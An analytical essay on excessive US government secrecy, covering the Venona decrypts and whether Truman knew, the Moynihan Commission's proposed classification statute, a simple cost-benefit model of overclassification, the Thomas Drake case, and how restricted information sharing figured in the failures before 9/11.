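Moynihan's main example of secrecy damaging the government was Venona, the Army's program to decode Soviet cables. The program began in February 1943, according to Benson's *The Venona Story*, a history published by the NSA. In December 1946 the Army linguist Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old message from Soviet intelligence that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. The Army told the FBI about its progress in 1947, and over the next few years the cables exposed Soviet agents including Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg. The CIA did not get an official briefing until 1953, according to Benson, or 1952, according to Moynihan.

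William Weisband, an American cipher clerk, told the Soviets about the program in 1948, and American officials discovered his betrayal in 1950. The American public did not learn that the United States had been reading the cables until decades later, and the first official release came in 1995. In the meantime, Americans argued bitterly, without seeing the best evidence, about whether Soviet spies had infiltrated their government.

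Moynihan wrote in his foreword that the Army and the FBI had not told President Truman either. In his source, the CIA's *Venona* (1996), the editors Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner had written only that Truman either never got a briefing or did not grasp its significance. Moynihan then found stronger evidence, which he published in a 1998 book: an FBI memo from October 1949 about a dispute over who should see the decoded messages. Admiral Earl Stone, the new head of military codebreaking, wanted to tell the President. General Carter Clarke objected, and by Clarke's account General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with Clarke. Bradley said he would personally take responsibility for advising the President if the contents demanded it. Moynihan concluded that Truman was never told, but the memo does not quite show that, because Bradley might have decided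 later to tell him.

Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, found a complication in the same batch of FBI files. On October 17, 1950, the FBI sent the White House a "carefully paraphrased" message, based on Venona, that identified Harry Dexter White, a former Treasury official, as a Soviet spy. Warner, by then the CIA's deputy historian, reviewed the dispute in the CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000). He agreed that Venona material had almost certainly reached the White House, but thought Truman's adviser probably never passed it on. The Korean War was getting worse, an election was days away, and gunmen had just attacked the house where Truman was staying. Truman had also been ignoring the FBI's allegations about White for years.

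Jerrold and Leona Schecter argued in a 2002 book that Moynihan was wrong and that Truman himself suppressed the secret. They wrote that Clarke told Truman about the decoding in June 1945, that Truman said it sounded "like a fairy story," and that Bradley kept Truman informed afterward. The columnist Robert Novak checked their footnotes for the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* (2003) and found that these claims all came from one man, a retired codebreaker named Oliver Kirby. White House records confirm that Clarke met Truman that June. But Kirby said Clarke described messages that revealed massive Soviet intelligence operations, and according to Benson the codebreakers could not read any part of those messages, or even tell that they came from Soviet intelligence, until 1946.

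The documents fit Warner's reading best. The White House probably got at least one disguised report, and Truman probably never learned that the evidence against White came from the Soviets' own cables. Knowing the source could have mattered, because he otherwise had good reason to distrust the FBI. In 1946 its director, J. Edgar Hoover, had sent the White House a list of supposed members of a Soviet spy ring, with Dean Acheson, the future secretary of state, at the top. Some of the other names were correct, but Truman had no way of knowing which ones.

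The Army had excellent reasons to hide Venona in 1946, and Benson and Warner thought that keeping it secret even in 1950, with a war on, was "not illogical." The stronger complaints are that the Army and the FBI shared the secret too narrowly, leaving out the CIA and probably the President, and that the government kept it for decades after the Soviets knew.

### What the commission recommended

The commission wanted Congress to set the basic rules of classification in a statute. Since the 1950s, nearly every change of party in the White House had brought a new executive order on classification, and agencies had to retrain their staff each time. Officials who disliked an order could wait for the next one. For example, agencies had not fully carried out Jimmy Carter's declassification rules when Reagan scaled them back. The commission acknowledged that the executive branch could make most of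 the proposed changes without Congress, but argued that past efforts to reform the system from inside had not lasted.

The Commission proposed a short statute that would let officials classify information only if there was a demonstrable need, under standards that weighed the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection. Classification would end after 10 years unless the agency certified that the particular information still needed protection, and after 30 years unless release would demonstrably harm a person or an ongoing government activity. The President would still set the detailed procedures, but would have to publish them and take public comments, as with ordinary regulations. A National Declassification Center would coordinate the release of old records.

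Other recommendations dealt with the people doing the classifying:

- Original classifiers would write down what damage they expected and how the information differed from what was already secret.
- Derivative classifiers would put their names on the documents they marked.
- Agencies would train both groups and consider their classification decisions in performance reviews.

The CIA and the Energy Department already required original classifiers to give written reasons and said the burden was small. Several of the remaining recommendations were about security clearances and computer security.

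The commission was skeptical of some popular alternatives. It had found no evidence that cutting the number of classification levels would reduce the amount classified, and it warned that narrower categories would not be a "silver bullet" because people determined to classify something would find a way. The same objection applies to some extent to the commission's own plan, since an official can learn to write a standard sentence about damage with as little thought as it takes to cite a category.

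### The Government Secrecy Act

On May 7, 1997, the commission's four members from Congress introduced the statute as the Government Secrecy Act, Moynihan and Helms in the Senate and Lee Hamilton and Combest in the House. Relyea set out the main objections. Some people thought the Constitution left classification to the President, although Congress had already legislated on nuclear secrets and intelligence sources. The bill also defined national security only as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States," which is as broad as the definition officials already used.

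The Senate's majority and minority leaders both became cosponsors of the bill in March 1998, and in June the Committee on Governmental Affairs approved a rewritten version. That version would have let officials classify information only if the expected harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest in it, and would have required written justifications for derivative decisions as well as original ones. It also barred courts from reviewing the decisions, so the agencies and the President would still have made the final decision on whether the harm was great enough. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it expired when that Congress ended.

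Almost two decades later, Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, was still urging Congress to pass a classification law and said most of what the commission recommended had never happened. Barack Obama's 2009 order created a National Declassification Center and required derivative classifiers to identify themselves. But it did not require officials to weigh the public interest before classifying, and any later president can replace it.

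## Why do officials classify too much?

Officials classify too much largely because a harmful release can ruin the person who allowed it, while a needless secret mostly harms other people. Nearly everyone who has studied the system accepts some version of this explanation. The main rival view is that officials are right to be cautious, because nobody can take back a release. A simple model of the decision helps to separate these explanations and to show how haste, rivalry and embarrassment contribute.

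### The decision as a threshold

Suppose an official is deciding whether to classify a document. Let p be the probability that releasing it does harm, D the size of that harm, and B the benefit people lose if it stays secret. The expected harm of release is p × D. Society should withhold the document when p × D is greater than B, which means when p is greater than B/D. If B is 1 and D is 50, the right threshold is 2 percent.

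A selfish official counts only the harm and benefit that fall on him. Suppose a bad release does 50 units of harm and needless secrecy loses 1 unit of benefit. Suppose also that he bears 10 percent of the harm, through damage to his career, but only 0.5 percent of the lost benefit, because the rest falls on colleagues, historians and voters. His shares are then 5 and 0.005, so he withholds whenever the probability of harm is above 0.005/5, or 0.1 percent, which is a twentieth of the right threshold of 1/50, or 2 percent.

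The official might have 1,000 documents, each with a 1 percent chance of doing harm. Releasing them all would bring a benefit of 1,000 and harm of about 500, because about ten would each do harm of 50. Society would gain about 500 overall. But the official expects his own share of the harm to be 50 and his share of the benefit to be 5, so he withholds every document.

An official classifies too much because he bears a larger share of the harm from leaks than of the harm from needless secrecy. If he bore the same share of both, whether 1 percent or 10 percent, he would use the right threshold. Harsher punishment for leaks therefore makes overclassification worse unless officials are also penalized more for needless secrecy.

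These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also assumes that the official knows p, that harm and benefit can be measured on one scale, that he must release all of the document or none of it, and that he can't change his decision later. It includes only one size of harm, but releasing a real document might have a large chance of causing a diplomatic quarrel and a tiny chance of getting an agent killed. The least fair assumption is that he cares only about himself. If he also counted a tenth of everyone's gains and losses as his own, his shares would rise to 20 percent of the harm and 10.5 percent of the benefit, and his threshold would be about 1 percent, which would remove half of the error.

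The amount of overclassification depends on how many documents have between a 0.1 and 2 percent chance of doing harm, so we can't work it out just from knowing that the threshold is too low. Even the right threshold keeps a lot of harmless information secret, because officials should withhold a document with a 3 percent chance of doing harm, although 97 out of 100 such documents would turn out to be harmless.

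### Who gets punished

Almost since the modern classification system began, reviews have complained that officials are punished for releasing too much information but rarely for withholding too much. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011), a Brennan Center for Justice study, quotes the Pentagon's Coolidge Committee, which found in 1956 that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for letting sensitive information out but rarely did so for overprotecting it. In 1958 a House subcommittee led by John Moss reported that it knew of no official who had been disciplined for classifying material that should have been public. The 9/11 Commission made a similar complaint in 2004.

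The written penalties for overclassifying have grown much harsher. Richard Nixon's 1972 order threatened officials with a reprimand, and only for repeated abuse. Jimmy Carter's order added suspension and dismissal for those who overclassified knowingly and willfully. The current order also covers negligence, and its penalties for wrongly classifying information are comparable to those for leaking it. Yet Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that any classifier had ever lost a job, or even the authority to classify, for overclassifying. They asked two leading experts, J. William Leonard and Steven Aftergood, neither of whom knew of a case, but did not search personnel files.

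Leonard (2016) told Congress in *Examining the Costs of Overclassification on Transparency and Security* that agencies had punished countless people for mishandling or disclosing secrets, many of them criminally, but that he knew of nobody who had ever been sanctioned for improperly classifying something. He had overseen the whole system for five years, so he would probably have heard of a serious case, though perhaps not of a quiet reprimand.

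The CIA did quietly reprimand some officials for overclassifying. Its *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976), an internal study released in 2012, mentions 33 recorded abuses of the classification rules at the agency between January 1973 and March 1974, of which 26 were cases of overclassification. The resulting reprimands were meant to educate more than to punish, and the agency kept them out of personnel files. Officials may therefore face a slight penalty for needless secrecy, but a private reprimand is much milder than prison.

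Rewards for accurate classification are just as rare. CIGIE (2019), a summary by the joint council of federal inspectors general, covers reviews at 13 agencies in 2013 and 2016. A 2010 law allowed agencies to reward employees for classifying accurately, but the inspectors general found no agency that had. They also reported no sanctions for bad classification decisions, although five of the 13 had found overclassification in 2013.

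### The Drake complaint

In April 2010 the Justice Department indicted Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency (NSA) official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Secrecy Czar Asks Court to Release NSA Document* describes ten felony counts against him. The first was for keeping a classified email titled "What a Success." Leonard joined the defense as an unpaid expert and read the email. He thought it was meant to rally the staff, and it revealed only several unclassified program nicknames.

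The Justice Department told Drake's lawyers in November 2010 that the email was Secret because it disclosed technical details of the NSA's capabilities and a specific level of effort. In March 2011 it told them that the email no longer needed protection, because the NSA had updated its classification guide in July 2010, three and a half months after the indictment. The government dropped all the felony counts in 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

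Leonard (2011) then filed a formal complaint with the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which he had once run. He asked it to find out whether officials at the NSA and the Justice Department had willfully classified the email, or kept it classified, in violation of the President's order. He wrote that he had seen equally bad classification decisions before, but never "a more willful example."

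John Fitzpatrick, the office's director at the time, dismissed the complaint on December 26, 2012. He found no violation in either the original classification or its continuation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed* (2013). Leonard replied that the first marking was improper but seemed like a reflex. He objected more to senior officials later relying on that marking to prosecute someone. Fitzpatrick answered that his office had no authority over decisions to prosecute, and that it was too narrow to treat one email as the main basis for the case.

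Leonard had worked for the defense, so he was not a neutral judge, and Fitzpatrick may have been right that nobody broke the rules willfully. But the two men hardly disagreed about the incentives. Fitzpatrick, whose job was to police overclassification, said that it was "less generally policed against" and that the culture of national security placed a high value on preventing disclosure. Drake had faced up to 35 years in prison, according to Leonard, while the people who classified the email and defended that decision faced no penalty.

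### Why colleagues rarely object

A cleared employee deciding whether to challenge a bad classification decision faces the same lopsided incentives as a classifier. A challenge takes up his time and may annoy his colleagues, while almost all of the benefit goes to other people. He may even have to take it to the official who made the decision. Goitein and Shapiro note that employees made 722 formal challenges in fiscal 2010, when there were nearly 77 million classification decisions.

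If a tenth of those decisions were wrong, there was about one challenge for every 10,700 mistakes. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the decisions repeated earlier ones, and one successful challenge to a classification guide could correct thousands of documents. It also leaves out informal questions to colleagues, which nobody counts. Even so, 722 challenges is very few. ISOO found that many employees did not know they could bring one, and some agencies had no procedure for it.

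### The quickest choice

Officials classify too much to save effort as well as to avoid punishment. Before a document can be made public, someone has to read it and think about what an enemy could do with it, while classifying it may take one click. In the example, the official's whole stake in the benefit of release was 0.005. If he weighs the effort of reading at more than that, his threshold falls below zero and he classifies everything without looking.

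Former staff of the Office of the Secretary of Defense told the Project on National Security Reform, which studied the system for the Pentagon in 2008, that tight deadlines led them to classify virtually all the papers they wrote before a decision. Software can make this habit worse. Many classified networks have a menu with a default classification level, which a writer in a hurry is likely to accept. At least one agency set its default to Unclassified, so accepting the default could also reduce secrecy.

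The best examples are in the CIA study and come mainly from interviews inside the agency. Many of the CIA's blank forms were preprinted with the words "Secret When Filled In," so the time cards and pay slips of employees who openly worked for the CIA were Secret. Until about 1974 some offices did not have a Confidential stamp, and if an officer forgot to mark a paper Secret, his secretary did it for him. One group of analysts routinely added codeword material, which needs a special clearance, to their reports. A small press on the seventh floor could then print the reports the same day, a day or so sooner than the ordinary print shop.

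No theory of caution can explain that last case. The analysts put extra secrets into a document in order to print it faster.

Officials can easily skip even the few steps the rules require. When the Justice Department wrote its first memo authorizing waterboarding, someone stamped it "Top Secret" but followed none of the other classification procedures. The stamp still kept the memo from Congress and the public for years.

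### Secrets as assets

Officials may classify even more readily when secrecy gets them something they want, such as attention. A general once told Harold Relyea, a longtime government expert on secrecy, that he only read things marked Top Secret, which gave anyone who wanted to reach the general a reason to use that marking. The CIA study found that analysts in 1976 published at the highest classification level because it gave their reports more status. This preference for classified material may have lasted, since the National Intelligence University (2023) describes an intelligence community that still strongly prefers classified sources to open ones, sometimes at the expense of accuracy.

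Agencies also compete for budgets and for access to the President, and they can use classification to keep information from rivals. Former intelligence officers told the Washington Post in 2010 that the CIA had moved some of its most sensitive information to a higher level so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it. The center's job was to combine information from different agencies. The CIA may have had a legitimate concern about how many people would read the material.

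An official can shut out critics inside his own government in the same way. Former CIA officer Melissa Mahle called it a "tried-and-true" tactic to move an operation into a channel that someone trying to block it cannot enter. When the FBI was wiretapping Martin Luther King Jr., one of its officials marked a memo Top Secret to reduce the chance of a leak to King. He worried that the Attorney General might confront King with the material, which would end the flow of information. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote on the memo that the Attorney General did not need a copy.

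It is hard to say how often officials classify information to protect their turf. Rodney McDaniel, the former National Security Council official who thought only 10 percent of classification was legitimate, blamed bureaucratic turf for as much as 90 percent. Together, his two figures would mean that haste, habit and honest caution cause no overclassification, which can't be right. Most of the other evidence is secondhand stories from former officials, who are probably more likely to tell stories about turf wars than about printed forms.

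### Hiding mistakes and crimes

When a document would embarrass an official, releasing it benefits the public but hurts him, so he will want to keep it secret even if it could never harm national security. The executive order on classification forbids classifying documents to prevent embarrassment. But the ban depends on the classifier's intent, and as Goitein and Shapiro point out, he can nearly always name some security reason.

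Officials have occasionally put the motive in writing. In 1947 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission sent staff a memo about radiation experiments on people, telling them to release nothing about human experiments that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and to classify such documents Secret. In the 1950s the government got money from Congress for heavy military cargo planes, turned them into luxurious passenger aircraft and classified the photographs. When a congressman wrote to ask about the planes, someone stamped his letter Secret.

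Other cases are less clear. Under George W. Bush, the NSA secretly wiretapped some international calls without warrants. Goitein and Shapiro doubt that exposure would have ruined the program, because the administration fought to continue the wiretapping after the press revealed it and persuaded Congress to publicly authorize parts of it. They conclude that the secrecy was at least partly meant to hide the program's weak legal basis. That may be true, but the argument is not very strong, because a program can lose much of its value through exposure and still be worth keeping.

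Erwin Griswold is a more persuasive witness because he was admitting that he had been on the wrong side of a famous case, which people seldom do for their own advantage. As Solicitor General in 1971, he asked the Supreme Court to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that classifiers' main concern was to avoid embarrassing the government.

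Official reviews have found much less concealment. The CIA study found no evidence that staff had used classification to hide inefficiency or administrative error, although it acknowledged that secrecy had sometimes concealed illegal acts, often ones that people recognized as illegal only later. The Intelligence Community Inspector General (2014) found no attempt to hide wrongdoing or embarrassment at the office of the Director of National Intelligence. But the review identified no needless classification at all, so it could not have found any with a bad motive. Aftergood (2015) was disappointed that it found none, since the director, James Clapper, had said at his confirmation hearing, "We do overclassify."

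Concealment is probably the reason for only a small share of overclassified documents. Some, such as a time card, contained nothing that anyone needed to hide. But concealment may still cause a large share of the damage, because the documents officials most want to hide are often the ones voters most need to see.

### Copying old markings

Much overclassification carries over from source documents without anyone deciding that the new document needs it. The CIA study called this "inherited classification" and estimated that it probably accounted for a major portion of the agency's misclassified material. An analyst writing a report would combine and paraphrase facts from several sources, often removing whatever had made them sensitive. He then had to give the report the highest classification of anything he had used, or spend time negotiating with the people who had classified the originals.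 A classified item making up 1 percent of a document could make the whole document secret.

The order in force at the time required agencies to mark each paragraph separately where practicable, which would have shown the analyst which facts were sensitive. The Defense Department had mostly complied, but the CIA had not.

In the model, p stays at its original estimate when people copy an earlier classification decision. Suppose the Lantern radar's range figure had a 5 percent chance of doing harm when the Navy classified it in 2026, and the chance falls to 0.01 percent once the Navy scraps the radar. Even the selfish official, with his threshold of 0.1 percent, would then release the figure. But nobody estimates p again, so changing the incentives of the trainer who copies the figure onto a slide would do little good unless someone also corrected the guide.

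CIA staff copied the end dates too. Under the 1972 order, most secrets were supposed to expire on a fixed schedule unless an official with Top Secret authority exempted them. At the CIA, secretaries typed the exemption on nearly every classified page, with an abbreviation meaning that the end date was impossible to determine. Senator Edmund Muskie put the exempt share of CIA information at 96 percent. The Defense Department's share was 50 percent. The CIA has more informants to protect, which may explain some of the difference. The study's own cover carries the same exemption and gives the declassification date as impossible to determine.

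### When caution is rational

A defender of the system could accept many of these stories and still say that officials are right to classify when they are unsure, because they can release a secret later but cannot take it back once it is out. The model left out this difference by assuming that the decision was final.

Suppose the benefit of release is still 1, but a year's delay would reduce it by 0.1, and after that year the official would know whether the document was harmful. If he releases it now, the expected gain is 1 − 50p. If he waits, he will release it only if it is harmless, so the expected gain is 0.9 × (1 − p). Waiting is better whenever p is above about 0.2 percent. A perfectly public-spirited official would therefore start withholding documents at about a tenth of the original 2 percent threshold, much like the selfish one.

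This argument is strong, but it only justifies keeping a document secret temporarily and then reviewing it. If nobody reviews the document after a year, the government learns nothing by waiting, and the right threshold goes back to 2 percent. The CIA study found that the agency declassified practically nothing until someone outside requested a document or the compulsory 30-year review came due. Officials who were withholding documents to learn more would have reviewed them sooner.

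The other defense is the mosaic argument, that an enemy can combine harmless facts into a dangerous picture. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Defense Department told a court that it sometimes had to classify a document "in which no single piece or part is itself classified." The CIA study called the mosaic argument valid in principle but often specious in practice, particularly when officials applied it to lists of unclassified items.

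Its force depends on what the enemy already knows. Suppose an enemy needs ten facts to work out Lantern's blind spot, and can get the tenth only if the Navy releases it. If he has an independent 50 percent chance of finding each of the other nine, there is about a 0.2 percent chance that releasing the tenth will let him work out the blind spot. If his chance of finding each one is 90 percent, that rises to about 39 percent. With a threshold of 2 percent, the Navy should release the fact in the first case and withhold it in the second. An official who always assumes the second case can justify classifying almost anything.

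Officials also face a coordination problem. Ten officials who each hold one of ten related facts might each correctly conclude that theirs is safe to release as long as the others stay secret. If all ten release their facts, an enemy can put them together. That is a good reason for one person to decide about the whole set and record the decision in a classification guide, but not for every official to classify his own piece just in case. Secrecy also stops the government's own staff from putting facts together, as Christopher Shays observed at the 2004 hearing of the House Committee on Government Reform.

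### Telling caution from self-interest

Since the right threshold may be very low, it isn't enough to show that most secrets are harmless. The best test would use documents that officials only just decided to withhold. Releasing 300 of them should do harm in about six cases if officials use a threshold of 2 percent, but would probably do no harm if the threshold is 0.1 percent. Investigators would have to follow the released documents for years, and they might miss some of the harm, because an enemy who learns something useful will not announce it.

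Nobody seems to have done this. The closest example in the CIA study is from 1975, when new laws had made it easier for the public to request documents. The CIA granted 886 requests in full or in part, some of them for papers that had been Top Secret. An officer who followed the program closely said the agency had been forthcoming but had not "given any secrets away." This is only mildly reassuring about release, because reviewers had read the documents first and held back whatever worried them, so the released papers were not borderline cases.

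A more practical test is whether classification changes with factors unrelated to harm. The CIA study found that officials classified more when it got their reports printed sooner or made a general read them, and caution gives no reason to do either. The time cards are almost as hard to defend as caution. Skewed incentives and habit clearly explain this kind of everyday secret better. Caution is a much more convincing explanation for secrets like the identity of a living informant, where D is enormous and even a very small p justifies secrecy.

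Officials should also become less cautious as the danger from disclosure falls. The CIA study describes how the Pentagon refused to declassify anything about the operation of an early-warning satellite, even though the press and a congressional committee had already made its workings public. The study accepts that governments sometimes have diplomatic reasons not to confirm what everybody knows, but says that using classification to protect such "nonsecrets" undermines the system.

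Finally, people with less at stake can judge the same documents. Members of ISCAP, the appeals panel, have as much reason as anyone to worry about irreversible releases, but most of the secrets they review belong to another agency. Leonard testified that from its first decision in 1996 through fiscal 2015, the panel overruled agencies at least in part 75 percent of the time. If agencies were withholding only out of justified caution, equally cautious reviewers should have agreed with them more often. But p may have fallen while an appeal waited in the panel's backlog. Asking the agency to decide again on the same day as the panel would remove that doubt.

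## What has excessive secrecy cost security?

Secrecy has hurt American security by keeping information from officials who could have used it. The best evidence comes from the months before the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the CIA had information about two of the hijackers that the FBI needed. But there is little sign that anyone had classified that information needlessly. Most of it deserved protection, and it didn't reach the right people because officials restricted access too tightly, misread the rules or never passed it on. Other supposed harms of secrecy, such as careless handling of real secrets, are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly what officials have said.

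### The 9/11 Commission's diagnosis

The 9/11 Commission (2004), the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, thought the biggest obstacle to piecing intelligence together was resistance to sharing it. It wrote that security rules "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation of information among agencies." People who shared information risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties and could expect few rewards. Nobody was punished for failing to share or had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassifying. The same incentives lead officials to keep too much from the public.

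The commission also blamed the principle of "need to know," under which people must show they need information before they can have it. This principle only works if someone can tell in advance who will need the information. An investigator can't ask for a cable if he doesn't know it exists. The commission wanted a "need to share" culture instead. Agencies would separate the facts in a report from the sources and methods behind them, so that as many people as possible could read some version of it. Other agencies could search for the report on a shared network, which would record who had looked at what.

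The case for need to know is that any extra reader might be a spy or a leaker. If each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 1 percent with 100 readers and about 63 percent with 10,000. If officials could reliably pick the 100 people who needed the secret, they should show it to nobody else. The commission's argument depends on officials often picking the wrong people.

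### Mihdhar and Hazmi

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA) analyzed communications linked to men named Khalid and Nawaf, and officials suspected they were part of a terrorist operation. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the NSA could have found Hazmi's full name in its own database. It didn't search because nobody had asked it to, and it saw its job as answering requests from agencies like the CIA.

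In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. It didn't tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist for suspected terrorists. He and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles on January 15. In March the CIA received a cable about Hazmi's flight. Several people in its Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but none of them acted on it.

The next lapse involved a source whom the CIA and the FBI shared. In January 2001 he looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and recognized Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the USS Cole three months earlier. That linked Mihdhar to the attack the FBI was investigating. But the FBI agent didn't speak the source's languages, and his CIA colleague usually didn't translate. The CIA described the identification only in internal reports that the agent had no access to. The 9/11 Commission noted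 that the agent and the CIA officer were friends, and thought the officer might not have understood why the identification mattered.

On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst met the FBI's Cole investigators in New York and showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The investigators asked why anyone had been following the people in them. The CIA analyst knew that Mihdhar had a visa and had planned to visit New York, and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. He volunteered none of this, and later explained that he was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar got a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

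The FBI analyst had searched an intelligence database for information about the Kuala Lumpur meeting. She found some NSA reports but nothing about the visa, because the CIA had not distributed its reports on tracking Mihdhar. This is good evidence for the commission's proposed network, since she was looking in a sensible place for information the government had. The search could have shown her the visa without revealing how the CIA had learned about it.

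### Misreading the wall

In August another FBI analyst found the old cables, and both men went on the watchlist on August 24. The FBI then started looking for Mihdhar. One of the Cole investigators wanted to join the search, but the analyst who had shown the photographs told him he couldn't because of "the wall," a set of restrictions on giving intelligence to criminal investigators. She also thought he had to destroy his copy of the search request because it contained NSA information. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die."

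She had misunderstood the rules. The NSA had approved passing its information to criminal investigators, who could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the existing Cole case. Instead, the search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The request was labeled "Routine," which gave him 30 days to start. On September 11 he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the failure to share on Justice Department memos from 1995. Barbara Grewe, a lawyer on the commission's staff, studied the wall in a monograph that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) later summarized. She found that the 1995 policies did not apply to CIA and NSA information, and that "there was no legal reason why the information could not have been shared." The government kept her monograph secret after releasing the staff's other three.

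Changing a document's classification would not have cleared up this confusion. The lopsided penalties may have contributed to it, since an analyst who refuses to share can always cite the manual. But there is no direct evidence that this analyst feared punishment, and she may have just misread the rules.

### Would sharing have stopped the attacks?

The commission thought the FBI might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi if it had searched harder, since both men used their real names in the United States. Even then, investigators would have needed luck to find them by September 11. The FBI could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and the commission thought detaining them might have derailed the plot. But it doubted that watchlisting them earlier would have stopped the plot by itself. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had coped when other operatives could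 not enter the country.

The commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. Five were mainly failures to share information with the FBI or its investigators, and the other five were mainly failures to make a plan or to understand what information meant. The commission did not blame any of the ten on a document that should have been unclassified.

Some of the facts were sensitive for good reason. The NSA reports linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, and al Qaeda might have changed how it communicated if it had learned that the United States knew. These facts should have reached more people inside the government, but that doesn't mean they should have been public. The June meeting is therefore evidence that access was too narrow, the same kind of harm an unnecessary compartment causes. People with full access to the March cable took no action,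 so it isn't evidence of excessive secrecy.

### Moussaoui

Zacarias Moussaoui was a French citizen who wanted to learn to fly a Boeing 747, although he had little flying experience and no plan to become a commercial pilot. His flight instructor reported him, and immigration officers arrested him on August 16, 2001, for overstaying his visa. The FBI agent on the case suspected he was planning a hijacking. But FBI headquarters decided that the evidence tying him to a foreign terrorist group was too weak for an intelligence warrant to search his laptop.

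The CIA's director, George Tenet, got a briefing on August 23 called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," while the FBI's acting director did not hear about the arrest until September 11. FBI headquarters sent other agencies a summary of the case that left out the agent's suspicion of a hijacking, and told the Minneapolis office not to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) its fuller report. A supervisor in Minneapolis sent the agent to the local FAA office to provide the missing details, but the FAA seems to have done nothing.

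Too much secrecy explains only part of this. Tenet knew the main facts, but he saw no connection to al Qaeda and considered it the FBI's case. The investigators lacked proof of that connection, which the United States did not yet have. British intelligence did not learn until September 13 that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp. The FBI also found out after the attacks that Ahmed Ressam, a terrorist already cooperating with investigators, recognized Moussaoui from the camps.

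The 9/11 Commission thought that publicity about Zacarias Moussaoui's arrest and a possible hijacking "might have derailed the plot." The best support comes from Ramzi Binalshibh, a plotter who had wired Moussaoui money. According to the commission, he said that Osama bin Laden and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was managing the operation, might have canceled it if they had known about the arrest. Mohammed did not hear about the arrest until after the attacks.

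That is the most direct evidence that openness could have prevented the attacks, but it isn't very strong. Binalshibh was guessing what two other men would have done. He also said that bin Laden already wanted the attacks to happen as soon as possible because he was worried about having so many operatives in the United States. News of an arrest might have led bin Laden to hurry the attacks instead of canceling them. And since Moussaoui was in custody on an ordinary immigration charge, the government might have been able to announce his arrest without declassifying anything.

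### Warnings that few people saw

Some of the commission's other cases involve secrecy more directly. Before the attacks, intelligence and planning documents about al Qaeda arrived at the Pentagon's Joint Staff in a red ziplock package, and many generals and admirals never had the clearances to read them. The commission also found that two presidents received a "narrow and unimaginative" set of options for dealing with al Qaeda. Secrecy may not explain those narrow options, because the military's leaders had other reasons to be cautious. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that firing expensive missiles at simple training camps was a waste.

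On December 4, 1998, President Clinton's daily intelligence briefing warned that bin Laden might be planning to hijack a plane and trade the hostages for prisoners. The 9/11 Commission thought that airport security might have improved permanently if more people had seen the warning, including key members of Congress. Aftergood's *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*, for the Center for American Progress, uses this as its main example of the harm done by secrecy. But the FAA, which had the power to tighten security, knew about the threat and still did little. Its intelligence office had summarized the threat by August 1999 and had even considered a suicide hijacking, which it judged unlikely. We can't know whether Congress would have pushed the FAA to do more if key members had seen the warning.

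The commission contrasted the quiet summer of 2001 with December 1999. Before the millennium celebrations, Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists, and an American customs agent caught Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The arrests were all over the news, and warnings reached police departments and airport managers who had never seen such information. The commission thought this openness helped mobilize the country at least as much as worries about the Y2K computer bug did. That may be right, but the arrests came first and caused much of the publicity, so they don't show that publicity helps catch terrorists.

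Similarly, before the Iraq war, reports questioning the credibility of an informant known as Curveball did not reach many of the analysts who needed them. His false claims about biological weapons helped make the case for war. A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction described the early doubts about him in the *Information Sharing* chapter of its 2005 report, but it concluded that poor sharing was not a central cause of the intelligence failure in Iraq.

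### Do too many secrets endanger the real ones?

Many critics argue that classifying harmless information makes important secrets less safe. At a 2004 House Committee on Government Reform hearing, Christopher Shays quoted the Information Security Oversight Office's view that this practice puts all classified information "at needless increased risk." The Moynihan Commission similarly argued in *Protecting Secrets and Reducing Secrecy* that these two goals can reinforce each other.

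Needless secrets make people take the Secret stamp less seriously, stretch security budgets, and require more people to hold clearances. If a base classifies its ordinary supply schedules, its clerks need clearances to read them. Each clerk may then get an account on a network that also holds war plans. In the earlier example, going from 100 readers to 200 would raise the annual chance of a leak from about 1 percent to about 2 percent.

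Nobody seems to have measured whether needless secrecy weakens security. Agencies with many needless secrets may suffer more leaks, but that could be because more people want to steal their secrets. A better test would be to declassify the harmless documents in some randomly chosen offices, then compare their security violations with those of similar offices.

Overclassification could also protect real secrets, because a spy has to sort through the harmless documents to find the valuable ones. The CIA relied on this idea when it removed unclassified papers from the archives to disguise which of the removed papers were sensitive. Even Shays allowed that overclassification might have provided "a needed security buffer" during the Cold War. The argument that needless secrets make real ones less secure is sensible, but so far mostly a hypothesis.

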